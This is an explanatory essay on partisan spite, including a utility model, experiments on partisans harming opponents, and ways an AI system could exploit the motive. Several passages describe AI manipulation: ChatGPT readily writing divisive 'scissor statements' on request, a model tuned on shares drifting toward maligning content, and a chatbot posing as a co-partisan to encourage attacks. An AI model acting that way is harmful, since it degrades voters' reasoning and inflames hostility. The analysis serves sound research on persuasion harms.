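# Partisan Spite as a Means of AI-Driven Manipulation

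## What is partisan spite, and how could an AI system exploit it?

Partisan spite is the willingness to make people worse off because they belong to the opposing political side, with no material gain to oneself and often at a loss. A voter acts on it when she backs a spending cut that will hurt her own town because she expects it to hurt the other party's towns more. Psychologists, economists and political scientists study parts of this motive under several names, and most of their political data come from the United States. Chatbots can now argue about politics and write campaign copy, so an AI system might be able to influence people by exploiting this motive. It could do so because someone asks it to, or because its makers reward it for getting reactions that hostile messages happen to produce.

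### Spite and its neighbours

Scholars disagree about whether spite has to cost anything. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, call an action spiteful when it directly harms someone and brings the actor no immediate benefit. Evolutionary biologists, they note, also require the actor to bear a cost. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, keep the cost and add a condition about motive: the harm is the end in itself, and any benefit that follows is secondary. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* has no cost requirement. The Center, a research group that works on conflict involving advanced AI, counts an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". One variety on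 its list is spite toward members of a particular group, and partisan spite is the political case of that. (Whether an AI system might itself be spiteful, which is what the Center worries about, is a different question from whether it can exploit spite in people.)

Several ordinary political feelings resemble spite but differ from it. Dislike is the mildest. A man who avoids chatting with his neighbour because her campaign sign irritates him dislikes her politics, but he would give up nothing to see her harmed. *Schadenfreude and the spread of political misfortune* defines envy as pain at someone else's good fortune. A volunteer whose campaign works out of a garage may envy the rival campaign its new office. Her envy might turn into spite, if she starts hoping for a burst pipe there, or it might just make her raise more money.

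Punishment is harder to separate from spite, because the punisher also intends harm. Watson and colleagues distinguish them by purpose: a punisher uses harm to change the target's future behavior. Someone who wants a senator from the other party prosecuted for taking bribes is asking for punishment. A rough check for spite is whether he would want the same for a senator from his own party.

A campaign that spends its last money on advertisements also makes its opponent worse off, but it is competing to win the seat. Kimbrough and Reiss based their laboratory measure on this difference between competition and spite. They ran auctions and looked for bidders who raised the price someone else would pay without intending to win the item themselves. A political equivalent would be a campaign manager who keeps spending to humiliate an opponent after the seat is safe.

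### A simple model

Economists often write concern for other people as a weight in a sum:

U = own payoff + β × the other's payoff

U is the value a person places on an outcome. A positive β means goodwill, zero means indifference and a negative β means spite. Suppose she can pay an amount c to take an amount h away from someone else. Her own payoff falls by c, and the second term changes by −βh, which is a gain if β is negative. She will pay when −βh is larger than c, which means β is below −c/h. In the online game that Watson and colleagues ran, a player could spend one point to take three from a partner, so under the model only players with a β below −1/3 would pay. If harm is free, any negative β is enough. A person with a β of −0.2 would look spiteful in an experiment where harm is free, but harmless in Watson and colleagues' game. Kimbrough and Reiss made the same point about costs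 in general, which is why they set the price of harm at zero.

Describing partisan choices requires two weights, one for the in-party (the party a person supports) and one for the out-party (the party a person opposes). A scholarship committee member who picks the applicant from her own party may want to help that applicant (a positive in-party weight) or to keep the money from the other one (a negative out-party weight). Her choice looks the same either way. Researchers can distinguish the two motives only by offering an option that harms the out-party and leaves the in-party no better off, as experiments on spiteful choices do.

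β has limits that matter for everything built on it. It describes choices and is silent on reasons. *The emergence of human prosociality* groups envy, schadenfreude and the urge to punish together as negative concerns for other people's welfare, and each of them would show up as a negative β. So would a plain wish to be ahead. Take someone who cares about her lead over the other person, with weight γ:

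U = own payoff + γ × (own payoff − the other's payoff)

Collecting the terms shows that she makes exactly the same choices as a person whose β is −γ/(1 + γ). If γ is one half, β is −1/3, the threshold in the online game. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, reviewed laboratory and field evidence and argued that people who pay to harm others are often trying to equal or surpass them in money or status, and that such behaviour only looks like spite. Watson and colleagues cite, as an example of spite, capuchin monkeys that cut off a partner's food whenever the partner had more, however the partner had got it. On Raihani and Bshary's account, the monkeys could equally have been trying to reduce the inequality.

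β also varies within a person. The same person can have a positive weight for a neighbour, zero for a stranger and a negative weight for a stranger wearing the opposing campaign's hat, and an insult can change any of these within a minute.

A message can also change what someone does without changing β. A post claiming that a tariff will ruin the other party's donors raises the harm h that a reader expects. A post insisting that the tariff will cost the reader nothing lowers c. Both posts make a spiteful choice more likely without making the reader more spiteful. An experimenter who sees behaviour change after a hostile message therefore still has to find out whether the message increased ill will or only changed h or c.

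### Three terms from political science

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate each party from 0 to 100. *The evolving study of political polarization* describes it as the emotional, identity-based side of partisan hostility. Bankert and Zingher (2026) distinguish it, as a product of group identity, from policy polarization, which comes from disagreement over issues. *Putting the affect into affective polarisation* reports that in the United States, people's warmth toward their own party has stayed fairly stable while their antipathy toward the other party has risen.

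Negative partisanship means political identity or voting that comes more from dislike of the out-party than from attachment to the in-party. Writers often treat the two terms as interchangeable. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, presents them as earlier and later names for the same trend. They do differ, though, as the Brazilian study *‘Them’ without ‘us’* shows. Researchers asked people whether they would describe themselves as "anti" a given party, a question that doesn't mention that party's voters. People with a stronger negative identity disliked those voters more, even after the researchers accounted for how much they disliked the party itself. Being against something can be an identity in its own right, but a vote against someone need not reflect such an identity. *The Electoral Consequences of Affective Polarization* summarises earlier American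 research that explained many negative votes as judgments of a sitting president's performance.

Partisan schadenfreude is pleasure at harm that befalls supporters of the out-party. The political scientist Steven Webster described its spread in *How Schadenfreude Is Poisoning U.S. Politics*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American. He gave examples from both parties: the glee of Donald Trump's opponents at his mug shot, and a conservative commentator who said his life was all about "owning the libs". A person can feel schadenfreude without acting on it. In the model, someone whose β lies between −c/h and zero enjoys the other side's bad luck but will not give anything up to cause it.

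Four imaginary voters show how these things separate.

| Voter | Own party | Other party | Gap | What the voter is like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 50 | 45 | Loves her party and has nothing against the other: affective polarization without hostility |
| Ben | 35 | 5 | 30 | Thinks little of his party and votes to keep the other one out: negative partisanship |
| Carla | 70 | 45 | 25 | Laughs when the other side's supporters are humiliated, but would vote against a law meant to hurt them: schadenfreude without spite |
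| Dev | 60 | 40 | 20 | Would accept a higher tax if it fell harder on the other party's towns: spite, with the smallest gap of the four |

People like Dev are probably rare, but they could exist, and a survey that used only feeling thermometers would rank Dev as the least polarized of the four.

Survey questions about schadenfreude have a weakness too, because they can capture attitudes other than pleasure. Webster reports that over 35 percent of respondents who accept the scientific consensus on climate change agreed that people who reject it "get what they deserve" when natural disasters strike them. Some of those respondents surely enjoyed the thought, but others may have been making a grim judgement about responsibility, which is closer to punishment than to pleasure.

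### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt, fair or unfair, to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper led from Google DeepMind, makes much the same distinction. It defines rational persuasion as offering relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Lying is one form of manipulation, but a message that is entirely true can also be manipulative.

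They argue that rational deliberation includes relevant emotional information, so an appeal to emotion is not necessarily manipulative. Suppose a chatbot truthfully tells a resident that her county commissioner, who belongs to the other party, took money from a chemical plant and then cancelled inspections of local wells, and it shows her the court records. Her anger is an accurate response to what he did, and it bears directly on whether she should vote for him. If the chatbot left out everything that might upset her, she would understand the situation less well.

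Suppose the chatbot then tells her that people like him are all in favour of the new school levy, so she should vote that down too. What it said about the wells is still true, but its appeal to a real wrong has started to become manipulation. It has moved her anger from the man who earned it to people who had no part in what he did, and is using that anger to sway her vote on the levy, though it can't help her decide whether the levy is a good idea.

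A harder case is the voter who wants the other side to suffer and learns, truthfully, that a certain bill will make it suffer. Given her preferences, that information is relevant, so a definition based on facts and reasons has trouble ruling it out. El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a distinction that helps a little, between influence that bypasses a person's awareness and influence that triggers emotions or desires she is fully aware of but that run against her own reasoned judgement. If she would be ashamed of the motive on a calm day, the message works against her judgement and counts as manipulation. If she would stand by the motive, she has not been manipulated, and the people with a complaint are those the bill will hurt. El-Sayed and colleagues allow for this too, since they distinguish between harm from the process of persuasion and harm from its outcome, and accept that even rational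 persuasion can have harmful outcomes.

They also concede that the theoretical distinction is hard to apply in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites solid health evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. Political messages can be mixed in the same way, which is one reason researchers who test AI models tend to count visible cues instead of judging whole messages. Recent experiments use a scheme of eight such cues. One is "othering and maligning", which means setting "us" against "them" and disparaging "them".

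### From a short story to chatbots

The idea of a machine that turns people against each other circulated as fiction before anyone could test it. In October 2018 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published the short story "Sort by Controversial". In the text that Alexander (2021) later allowed a podcast to record, the narrator works at a company that trains a neural network on 1.7 billion online comments to predict controversy. The network then starts to write "scissor statements", claims that seem obviously true to some people and obviously false to others, so that each side can only conclude that the other is stupid or acting in bad faith. The programmers try one on themselves, about how to design their own software, and four colleagues are soon fighting over it. Boing Boing recommended the story at the time as a metaphor for an "engagement-maximized political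 climate".

Alexander had argued in an earlier essay, "The Toxoplasma of Rage", that contentious causes spread further partly because taking a side lets people prove their commitment to their group. The story goes well beyond that, because a scissor statement makes enemies of people who were getting along. Exploiting partisan spite should be easier, since a writer needs only to find an existing enmity and give people a way to act on it.

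One reader later asked ChatGPT to explain scissor statements and then to write some. It wrote lines about climate change, guns, abortion and the police. When the reader asked for more triggering versions, it added short first-person scenes with an infuriating coworker or uncle. Other readers objected that the lines took familiar sides in familiar quarrels and were provocative only because of their rude wording. The experimenter then spent an hour trying to sharpen a single paragraph and reported little improvement. Some commenters were more bothered by how readily ChatGPT had complied. Nobody measured whether the lines divided anyone, and the model is now several generations old, so the episode is evidence that ChatGPT would try to write divisive statements on request, but hardly any evidence that they would work.

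### Three routes

El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons why persuasion through direct conversation with a chatbot differs from older kinds. The chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, a long exchange allows influence in steps too small to notice, and humans review at most a small fraction of the conversations. A chatbot can also learn whom a user resents when the user mentions it, while the writer of a leaflet has to guess.

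An AI system can also write for someone else. A campaign, fundraiser or foreign propagandist might ask for fifty versions of an attack on the other party and post the best ones, and readers may never know that a machine was involved. El-Sayed and colleagues count text that people can reuse verbatim as AI persuasion, but not general advice on how to be persuasive. The hostile intent comes from the customer, and the system adds speed, volume, low cost and perhaps skill.

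The remaining route requires no hostile intent. Suppose a company adjusts a model toward whichever of two posts gets more shares. If posts that malign the other party tend to get more shares, the adjustments will push the model toward writing them, even if nobody at the company asked for this or noticed it. Alexander's fictional network is an extreme version. In practice the routes can merge. For example, a campaign might rent a writing tool that its vendor has tuned on donation clicks, or people might chat with a model that its developer has tuned on user ratings.

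### Four claims

"AI exploits spite" sounds like one claim. It is really four, and each can be true while the next is false.

1. The motive exists. A meaningful number of partisans would see the other side worse off for no gain to themselves, and some would pay for it.
2. A message can activate it, so that a person who was thinking about bus fares starts thinking about making the other side pay.
3. Activation changes what people believe or do, beyond how they feel for the next few minutes.
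4. It does so better than other appeals, such as facts, party loyalty or hope.

In surveys that Webster describes, schadenfreude was the strongest predictor of whether people said they would vote for a candidate who promised to harm the other party's supporters. In a follow-up study, however, most Americans did not prefer such candidates. Support for them seems to be real but concentrated in a minority, though Webster adds that it is most likely among ideologically extreme partisans, the people who vote in primaries.

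In the Harvard Gazette's *Think the viral meme of that legislator is funny?* (2025), the philosopher Susanna Siegel suggests one way to activate partisan spite. She argues that people who are told their opponents are celebrating their pain may well become indifferent to the opponents' pain, or glad of it. The accusation does not have to be true, and such messages spread easily because they seem complete without any context. Siegel presents no experiment to support this psychological conjecture, but a language model could write such messages in seconds and a researcher could test their effect.

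Many alarming stories about media lack strong evidence that it changes people's behaviour. Shares and clicks show that people reacted to a message, but not that it changed their minds. A furious reader may share a post, comment on it at length and then vote as he would have anyway.

Whether spite persuades voters better than other appeals matters more on some routes than on others. If plain facts move voters just as far, a developer who tunes a model purely to change votes won't particularly push it toward spite. A developer who tunes for shares still might, since the messages people share may not be the ones that persuade them. A campaign will use whatever its consultants believe works, even if they are wrong. A propagandist who wants citizens to loathe each other has reason to use hostility even if it wins no more votes than facts do.

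## Do partisans want to hurt the other side, or mainly to favour their own?

American partisans have grown colder toward the other party, and some will take money from its supporters if given the chance. It is harder to establish whether they act out of malice. In most experiments that seem to show spite, partisans may instead be acting out of loyalty to their own party, for strategic reasons, or because they don't want to see themselves as having helped the other side.

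### Dislike in surveys

Several findings suggest that partisanship has come to depend more on hostility to the other side. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, the average rating of the opposing party on a 0-to-100 feeling thermometer fell from 48 to 31 among people interviewed live, according to Good Authority. In a national poll in February 2018, 71 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of Democrats said harm from the other party's policies was a major reason for belonging to their own. Experiments published in 2015 found that partisans discriminated against opponents more than people discriminated by race, and the researchers pointed to the lack of any social norm against partisan discrimination. In 2017, the political scientists Alan Abramowitz and Steven Webster published a Politico article titled "'Negative partisanship' explains everything".

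In *Negative partisanship is not more prevalent than positive partisanship*, Lee, Lelkes and colleagues (2022) used several nationally representative surveys and two experiments to test whether partisans are driven more by dislike of the other party than by attachment to their own. They found that most Americans' partisanship was either equally positive and negative or more positive than negative. The exception was "leaners", people who call themselves independents but admit to preferring one party. In the experiments, favouritism toward the in-party and bias against the out-party were about equally strong.

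These findings are compatible with the falling thermometer ratings, because partisans can grow colder toward the other party and still like their own more than they dislike the other. For example, a rating of 31 is 19 degrees below the neutral point of 50, so someone who rates the other party 31 and their own party above 69 is still more attached than repelled.

The answer also depends on the measure. A thermometer comparison shows whether warmth toward one's own party or dislike of the other is stronger. Lee and colleagues also asked whether people define their partisanship by what they are or by what they are not, and measured positive and negative identity separately, so someone could score high on both. Lelkes, in *What Do We Mean by Negative Partisanship?*, argues that scholars and journalists have used one term for both strong dislike of the out-party and an identity built on not belonging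 to it. He concludes that neither should be used as a substitute for the other, and that disdain is not more common than warmth.

Bankert and Zingher cite earlier work by Bankert in which many partisans were deeply attached to their own party without corresponding animus toward the other. They also cite research by Lilliana Mason suggesting that hostility grows when people's party, ideology and social identities align. Even strong partisans tend to be more moderate about the other side when those identities conflict. In Germany, too, a three-wave survey around the 2021 federal election measured positive and negative party identity on matching scales, which were independent of each other and equally stable.

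A low rating for "the Republican Party" may also be a poor guide to how someone feels about a Republican neighbour. *Who Do You Loathe* reports a nationally representative survey in which Democrats and Republicans felt substantially warmer toward ordinary people in the opposing party than toward its politicians or the party itself. This difference also matters a great deal in the money experiments.

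### Three dollars, or six

People lose nothing by answering a survey in a partisan way, so they can use their answers to show support for their party. *The Economic Consequences of Partisanship in a Polarized Era*, by McConnell, Margalit and colleagues, reports a test with real money. In the early summer of 2015, the researchers surveyed a nationally representative American panel and offered respondents a choice of thank-you payments at the end. Respondents could take $3, or they could take $6 on condition that the researchers also gave $4 to the national committee of the party they opposed. The $3 was chosen by 75.4 percent of respondents.

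In the model with a weight β on the other side's payoff, accepting the larger offer is worth 3 + 4β more to the respondent than refusing, because it brings her 3 extra dollars and the other party 4. She refuses when this value is negative, which means β is below −0.75. If spite were her only motive, she would have to be willing to give up more than 75 cents to make the other party lose a dollar.

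Some respondents were offered $9 instead of $6. Refusing now cost them $6, so it required a β below −1.5, twice as much ill will, yet the share who refused fell by only about 5 percentage points. Taken literally, this means that around 71 percent of Americans with a party preference would rather take a dollar from the other party than receive $1.50 themselves, and that hardly anyone has a β between −0.75 and −1.5. That gap is strange, because ill will should vary smoothly from person to person. Respondents seem more likely to have been following a rule, such as "I don't give money to those people", than weighing how much money they would lose by refusing.

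McConnell and colleagues ran a check that supports this suspicion. They told another group that the $4 would go to an association promoting the interests of states on the far side of the Mississippi River, a boundary with almost no significance in American politics, and 33.7 percent still turned down the extra money. Few of them can have refused out of hostility to people across the river. Some probably dislike conditions attached to a payment, suspect a trick, or don't want to fund a lobby they have never heard of. Whatever their reasons, the same reluctance must account for part of the 75 percent.

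A general aversion to political donations explains less. In a follow-up, 85 percent of online workers accepted a higher payment that came with a donation to their *own* party, so about 15 percent seem to avoid any such deal. Strategy also plays some role. A Democrat might refuse to fund Republicans because she fears what they would do in office, without wishing their voters harm. McConnell and colleagues offset the donation by giving to both parties and found that some respondents had acted on such practical concerns, though the researchers judged animus to be an important motive.

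That leaves identity. Suppose giving to the other party makes a person feel worse about herself by an amount k, however small the gift. She then refuses the $6 offer when

3 + 4β − k < 0

and with no spite at all (β = 0), any k above 3 is enough. An experimenter could separate k from β by changing the size of the donation. If the other party were to get 40 cents instead of $4, a purely spiteful person would refuse only with a β below −7.5, so refusals should collapse. A person protecting her self-image would refuse just as before. McConnell and colleagues varied what the respondent earned but kept the donation at $4, so their results can't distinguish the two.

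### At work and in the shop

The same researchers got a different answer when they disguised their tests as ordinary work and shopping. They hired 1,232 people online to correct a page of text for a new software company. Depending on the version, the company's founders had met while working for a non-profit, raising funds for the Democrats or raising funds for the Republicans. The workers then said how much pay they would want for another job. Those who shared the founders' party asked for 22 cents (6.5 percent) less than those given the non-profit version. Those from the opposing party asked for about the same as the non-profit group, only one cent more.

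In the shopping test, 1,657 people received an email offering a $50 gift card for $25, supposedly left over from work with volunteers. Mentioning volunteers from the recipient's own party nearly doubled the response rate compared with mentioning a neutral non-profit. Mentioning the other party's volunteers did not lower it. "We don't seem to penalize counter-partisans," Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, said in a Stanford business school article (Walsh, 2018).

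This is some of the best evidence that partisans favour their own side more than they punish the other, because the participants had no reason to perform for a pollster. But the evidence is still thin. The margin of error on the wage result allows for a penalty against the other side of about 20 cents, nearly as large as the discount for co-partisans. Only 44 people answered the gift-card email, and 95 percent of the recipients leaned Democratic because the researchers found them through a petition on climate change.

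McConnell and colleagues suggest that the stakes explain why these results differ from those of their $3 experiment. Refusing a few dollars in a survey is a cheap way to express dislike, while a freelancer who overcharges clients because of their politics may lose work. The survey also asked people to give the other party something, while the wage and shopping tests asked them only to do business with its supporters.

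### A loss at home rather than a gift to the enemy

Gershon and Fridman (2022), in *Individuals prefer to harm their own group*, compared giving money to one side with taking it from the other. In their main experiments, which used samples matched to the census in the United States and Britain, the researchers promised donations to organisations on both sides of a political divide and let participants change the amounts. Some participants chose between adding a dollar to their own side's donation and subtracting a dollar from the opponents'. Others chose between adding a dollar to the opponents' donation and subtracting a dollar from their own side's.

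When the options were pleasant, 72.5 percent of participants chose to help their own side. When the options were unpleasant, about 74 percent chose to hurt their own side rather than help their opponents. The pattern held for abortion, gun control and party politics, and for both liberals and conservatives.

No fixed set of feelings toward the two sides can produce both results. Let α be the weight a person puts on a dollar for her own side, and β, as before, the weight on a dollar for the other. With the pleasant options, she helps her own side if α is greater than −β, so that her loyalty outweighs her ill will. With the unpleasant options, she hurts her own side if −β is greater than α, so that her ill will outweighs her loyalty. Nearly three quarters of choices in the first condition point to stronger loyalty, and nearly three quarters in the second point to stronger ill will. The researchers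 assigned people to the conditions at random, so the two groups should have been alike. If everyone had faced both choices, at least 47 percent of the responses would have contradicted each other.

Gershon and Fridman's explanation is that people choose whatever best protects their identity as group members, and that supporting something expresses that identity more strongly than opposing something does. Giving to their own side is then the most attractive option and giving to the opponents the most repellent, with taking money from either side somewhere in between. A simple wish to minimise the opponents' money would explain why people take a dollar from their own side rather than give one to the opponents. But it would also predict that people choosing between giving a dollar to their own side and taking one from the opponents would choose to take, and most did not.

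In another experiment, on abortion, researchers asked 268 Americans how much they would take from their own side's $10 donation to avoid adding one dollar to the other side's. The average was $3.85, well above the median of $1.50, because 28 percent of participants gave up the whole $10. That fits a fixed aversion like k better than a careful comparison of gains and losses.

The direct evidence for the identity account is mixed. Participants who said that helping the other party would make them feel like a worse Democrat or Republican were less likely to do it, while their beliefs about which side spent money more effectively made no detectable difference. But they answered the question about identity after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice, and the average difference between the two options was only about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. In another experiment,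 30 percent of people who first wrote about a time when they strongly identified with their party added a dollar to the opponents' donation, compared with 41 percent of those who wrote about a typical Monday evening. This result fits the identity account but does not rule out spite, because recalling such a time could easily increase dislike of the other party as well as pride in one's own.

The most revealing result came when the researchers told some participants that 70 percent of people who shared their view on abortion had chosen to add money to the opposing side, and quoted one of them: "I care way too much about my cause to take money away from it." The share willing to help the opponents rose from 39 to 58 percent. If hatred had driven the original choices, it is hard to see why a sentence about loyalty would change so many of them. When the researchers instead reported that most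 allies had refused, with a quotation about disliking the other side too much to give it money, almost nothing changed, apparently because participants had already assumed this.

The norm experiment suggests how a writer, human or machine, could get people who aren't spiteful to act as if they were. If a message describes a compromise on road repairs as a gift to the other party, accepting it feels disloyal. A voter who rejects the compromise for that reason loses her road repairs, even if she doesn't hate anyone. But Gershon and Fridman's participants were choosing between donations, so applying the result to policy is a guess.

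Their finding also weakens when the choice involves individuals instead of organisations, though estimates of how much differ. When Kasper and colleagues repeated the unpleasant choice with individuals, 70 percent of participants preferred to benefit a member of the opposing group. Fridman and Gershon (2023), in *Reply to Kasper et al*, ran both versions and found that 33 percent would help an opposing organisation and 47 percent an opposing individual. They had expected a difference like this, because helping one person is less of a political statement and taking money from an ally makes people feel unkind.

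### Taking money from a stranger

Earlier research on groups with a real history of enmity found that people were much more willing to withhold help from a rival group than to harm it. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, few people harmed the rival group, but many declined to help it even when helping was free. Among groups divided by morality, 85 percent of those who contributed to their own side chose the option that did not help the other side. One possible reason is that most people judge a harmful act more severely than a failure to help.

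Some experiments let partisans hurt the other side directly. In one, which ran in five waves between late 2016 and January 2021, 3,535 Trump and Clinton voters were told how a stranger had voted and made three choices about whether to reduce that stranger's payment. In two, they could cut the payment from 100 points to 85 without changing their own. In the other, cutting it from 100 points to 70 also reduced their own payment by 20 points. The researchers counted anyone who took away any points as having acted spitefully.

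| Who decided | Stranger was a Clinton voter | Stranger was a Trump voter |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton voters | 35% | 47% |
| Trump voters | 47% | 50% |

Clinton voters were clearly more likely to take points from a Trump voter than from one of their own. Trump voters took points from about half of all strangers and did not treat the two sides significantly differently. Across the whole sample, 47 percent harmed an opposing voter and 41 percent harmed a fellow voter, a difference of 6 percentage points. Much of the apparent nastiness therefore had nothing to do with party.

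Some of that nastiness may not have been spite. The total at stake was 12 cents, and a participant who doesn't care about a stranger's pennies can click anywhere on a scale that doesn't affect her own payment. In one of the free choices, the stranger also started out ahead, with 100 points to the decider's 70, so a person who dislikes being behind would cut any stranger's payment. Participants had also played a competitive auction beforehand, which might have made them more combative. None of this explains why Clinton voters treated the two camps differently. The researchers guessed that Clinton voters saw Trump voters as immoral, or expected spite from them and responded with their own.

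More recent work found a larger partisan effect. Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, ran what they call the nastiness game in autumn 2024, weeks before a presidential election. Person A gets $2.50 and can keep it or send it to Person B. If A sends it, B keeps $2.50 either way and decides whether A receives $3.75 or nothing. B gains nothing by leaving A empty-handed, and A has just trusted B.

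Of 494 Democratic and Republican voters, 8.1 percent chose to leave a supporter of their own party with nothing, and 34.0 percent did so to a supporter of the opposing party. At least about 26 percent therefore did this only to opponents. Democrats and Republicans behaved similarly. In a follow-up with about a thousand new participants, 28.5 percent of the comparison group left an opponent with nothing, so the first result was not a fluke.

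Participants also played with a stranger of unknown politics, whom they treated about as well as a co-partisan. The discrimination in B's decision therefore came almost entirely from treating opponents worse, the reverse of the pattern in the wage and shopping tests. Fetchenhauer and colleagues think this indicates hostility, and they have a good case for this game. The low baseline of 8 percent suggests that few people clicked carelessly. The harm was also many times larger than in the 12-cent experiment, although only one in ten participants was paid based on a decision.

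People who left an opponent with nothing often thought this was the right thing to do. When the researchers asked what B should do, their most common answer was the most extreme one available, that A should get zero. That makes their behaviour look a little like punishment, even though punishing someone in a one-off anonymous game can't teach them a lesson.

It may also have been retaliation for something most opponents were not going to do. Participants in A's position expected only 36 percent of opponents to let them have the $3.75, but 66 percent did. They were right that opponents would treat them worse than allies would, but they expected nearly twice as many to treat them badly as actually did. Fetchenhauer and colleagues did not test whether correcting this belief would change behaviour. If it would, a message that exaggerates the other side's malice could increase spite among people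 who think they are only retaliating.

People can treat an opponent badly without feeling spite. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* (2024) describes an experiment with 1,698 partisans in the last two days of the 2022 midterm campaign. Participants could take $1.80 and leave a partner 30 cents, or take $1.50 and give the partner the same. The selfish option pays the participant 30 cents more and the partner $1.20 less, so anyone with a β below 0.25 will choose it, including people who wish the partner mildly well. Just under 20 percent chose it with a co-partisan, 28 percent with a partner whose politics they didn't know, and 40 percent with an opponent. The rate for unknown partners falls between the other two, which suggests both favouritism towards co-partisans and animus towards opponents, in roughly similar amounts.

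In another version, the partner's payment was hidden until the participant clicked a button. About two thirds did not click, and most of them took the larger payment for themselves. The gap between how participants treated co-partisans and opponents fell from about 21 points to under 10, because people became much more selfish toward their own side. Part of their apparent warmth toward co-partisans seems to have been a reluctance to be seen, or to see themselves, short-changing an ally. Someone determined to hurt an opponent should want to click, to avoid accidentally choosing the option that pays the opponent well, but participants matched with opponents were no more likely to click than those matched with co-partisans. This is only weak evidence against spite, because kind people also have a reason to click, and fewer of them may do so for an opponent, which could mask extra clicks by spiteful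 participants.

### Voting for harm

Partisans can hurt the other side by voting for candidates who promise to do so. In *Partisan Schadenfreude and the Demand for Candidate Cruelty*, Webster, Glynn and Motta (2021) told respondents about a candidate whose ideology was unknown but who promised policies that would "disproportionately harm" supporters of the opposing party. More than a third said they were more likely than not to vote for such a candidate. Schadenfreude predicted their answers much better than strong partisanship or extreme ideology did.

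That third is close to the share who left an opponent with nothing in the nastiness game, which is suggestive but may be a coincidence. A respondent who hears that a candidate will harm her opponents can also infer that he is probably on her side. His ideology is left blank, so the promise of harm is her only clue to whether he would protect her health insurance or raise her taxes. Some of the support for him may therefore be ordinary partisan voting. A hypothetical vote also has no consequences for the respondent, and the correlation with schadenfreude doesn't establish that the pleasure causes the vote. A better test would compare him with a candidate from the same party who has the same platform but doesn't promise harm.

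### Hostility for an audience

People also express more or less hostility depending on who is listening. *Animosity is for the Audience* uses the 2012 American National Election Studies, which unusually recorded each interviewer's party. It compares respondents who had the same interviewer, so differences in interviewers' personality or technique could not distort the result. Respondents voiced significantly more animosity to an interviewer who shared their party and less to one from the other party.

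The same researchers then ran an online experiment with 1,510 people. Participants attacked the out-party and praised their own party more often once they learned that their partner was a co-partisan. They were also substantially more likely to attack if the partner had done so in the previous round. An ally's insult apparently encourages people to add their own. A chatbot that presented itself as a fellow Democrat could repeatedly encourage attacks this way, although nobody in this experiment was talking to a machine.

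Partisan hostility may not be equally strong everywhere. *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which right-leaning Reddit users moralised more about politics when they were among ideological allies, while the tone of left-leaning users stayed fairly steady. Moralising is not the same as hostility, and people choose which forums to join, so this is a related finding and not a replication.

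A desire to impress others can't fully explain partisan hostility, because people also express it in private. Good Authority notes that Americans give the opposing party even lower ratings when they fill in the survey alone online than when they talk to an interviewer. Gershon and Fridman told some participants that their donation choices would be public and others that they would be anonymous, and both groups behaved the same way. Most people are probably more polite about the other party when they don't know a live interviewer's politics than when the interviewer shares their views.

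### Beyond the United States

Nearly all of these experiments were run in the United States, where the two-party system may make partisans unusually hostile to each other. Britain offers the best comparison. Among Gershon and Fridman's British participants, 33 percent would add a dollar to the opposing party's side rather than subtract one from their own, compared with 21 percent of Americans given the same choice about their parties. Partisans in both countries were averse to helping the other side, though the aversion was somewhat weaker in Britain.

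In *The limits of Brexit prejudice*, Phillips (2025) studied a newer British division, between people who identify as Leavers and as Remainers. His survey experiments in 2019 and 2023 found clear prejudice between the camps, at almost the same level both times. Both favouritism towards one's own side and dislike of the other contributed, but dislike had the more robust effects. Political identities evidently can produce animus without two old parties behind them, though showing prejudice in a survey is different from paying to hurt someone.

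Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, measured how people divide money between a member of their own group and a member of a rival one, with no money for themselves at stake. Their participants included German students, fans of two rival German football clubs, American partisans, and Nyangatom people in Ethiopia, many of whom have lost relatives to violence between groups. About 94 percent of the observations fell into types that either treated the two groups alike or mildly favoured their own, so the strongly hostile type could make up at most 6 percent.

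That figure pools very different groups, so it is not an estimate for partisans. But Böhm and colleagues also had 425 American partisans play a game in which they could keep their money, spend it to help their own team, or spend it to help their team and hurt the other. Participants' concern for their teammates and their preference for teammates over rivals both helped predict their choices. Together, these explained about a fifth of the variation in spending that helped their team without hurting the other, but only 4 percent of the variation in spending that did both.

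### How common is costly spite?

The American results can be lined up by how much ill will each choice would require if β were the only thing behind it.

| What participants did | To whom | β required | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took an extra 30 cents, costing the other $1.20 | An opposing voter | below 0.25 | 40% |
| Left the other with nothing, at no cost | An opposing voter | below 0 | 34% |
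| Gave up $3 to block a $4 donation | The opposing party | below −0.75 | 75% |
| Gave up $6 to block a $4 donation | The opposing party | below −1.5 | 71% |

The share more than doubles when the target changes from a voter to a party. If β were a single fixed quantity, the share would fall from each row to the next, because each row requires more ill will than the one above. The samples and years differ, but that can hardly explain a 41-point rise. Either people feel far more spite toward parties than toward the voters who support them, or something other than spite explains most refusals to fund a party.

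Partisans probably do some of both. The survey in *Who Do You Loathe* supports the idea that people hate parties more than voters. But a third of the Mississippi group refused even though the beneficiary meant nothing to them, and that alone could account for nearly half of the 75 percent. Strategy, identity and spite would have to explain the remaining 42 points. The contradictory choices that Gershon and Fridman found suggest that identity explains a large part of them, perhaps the largest, though no experiment has measured all three together.

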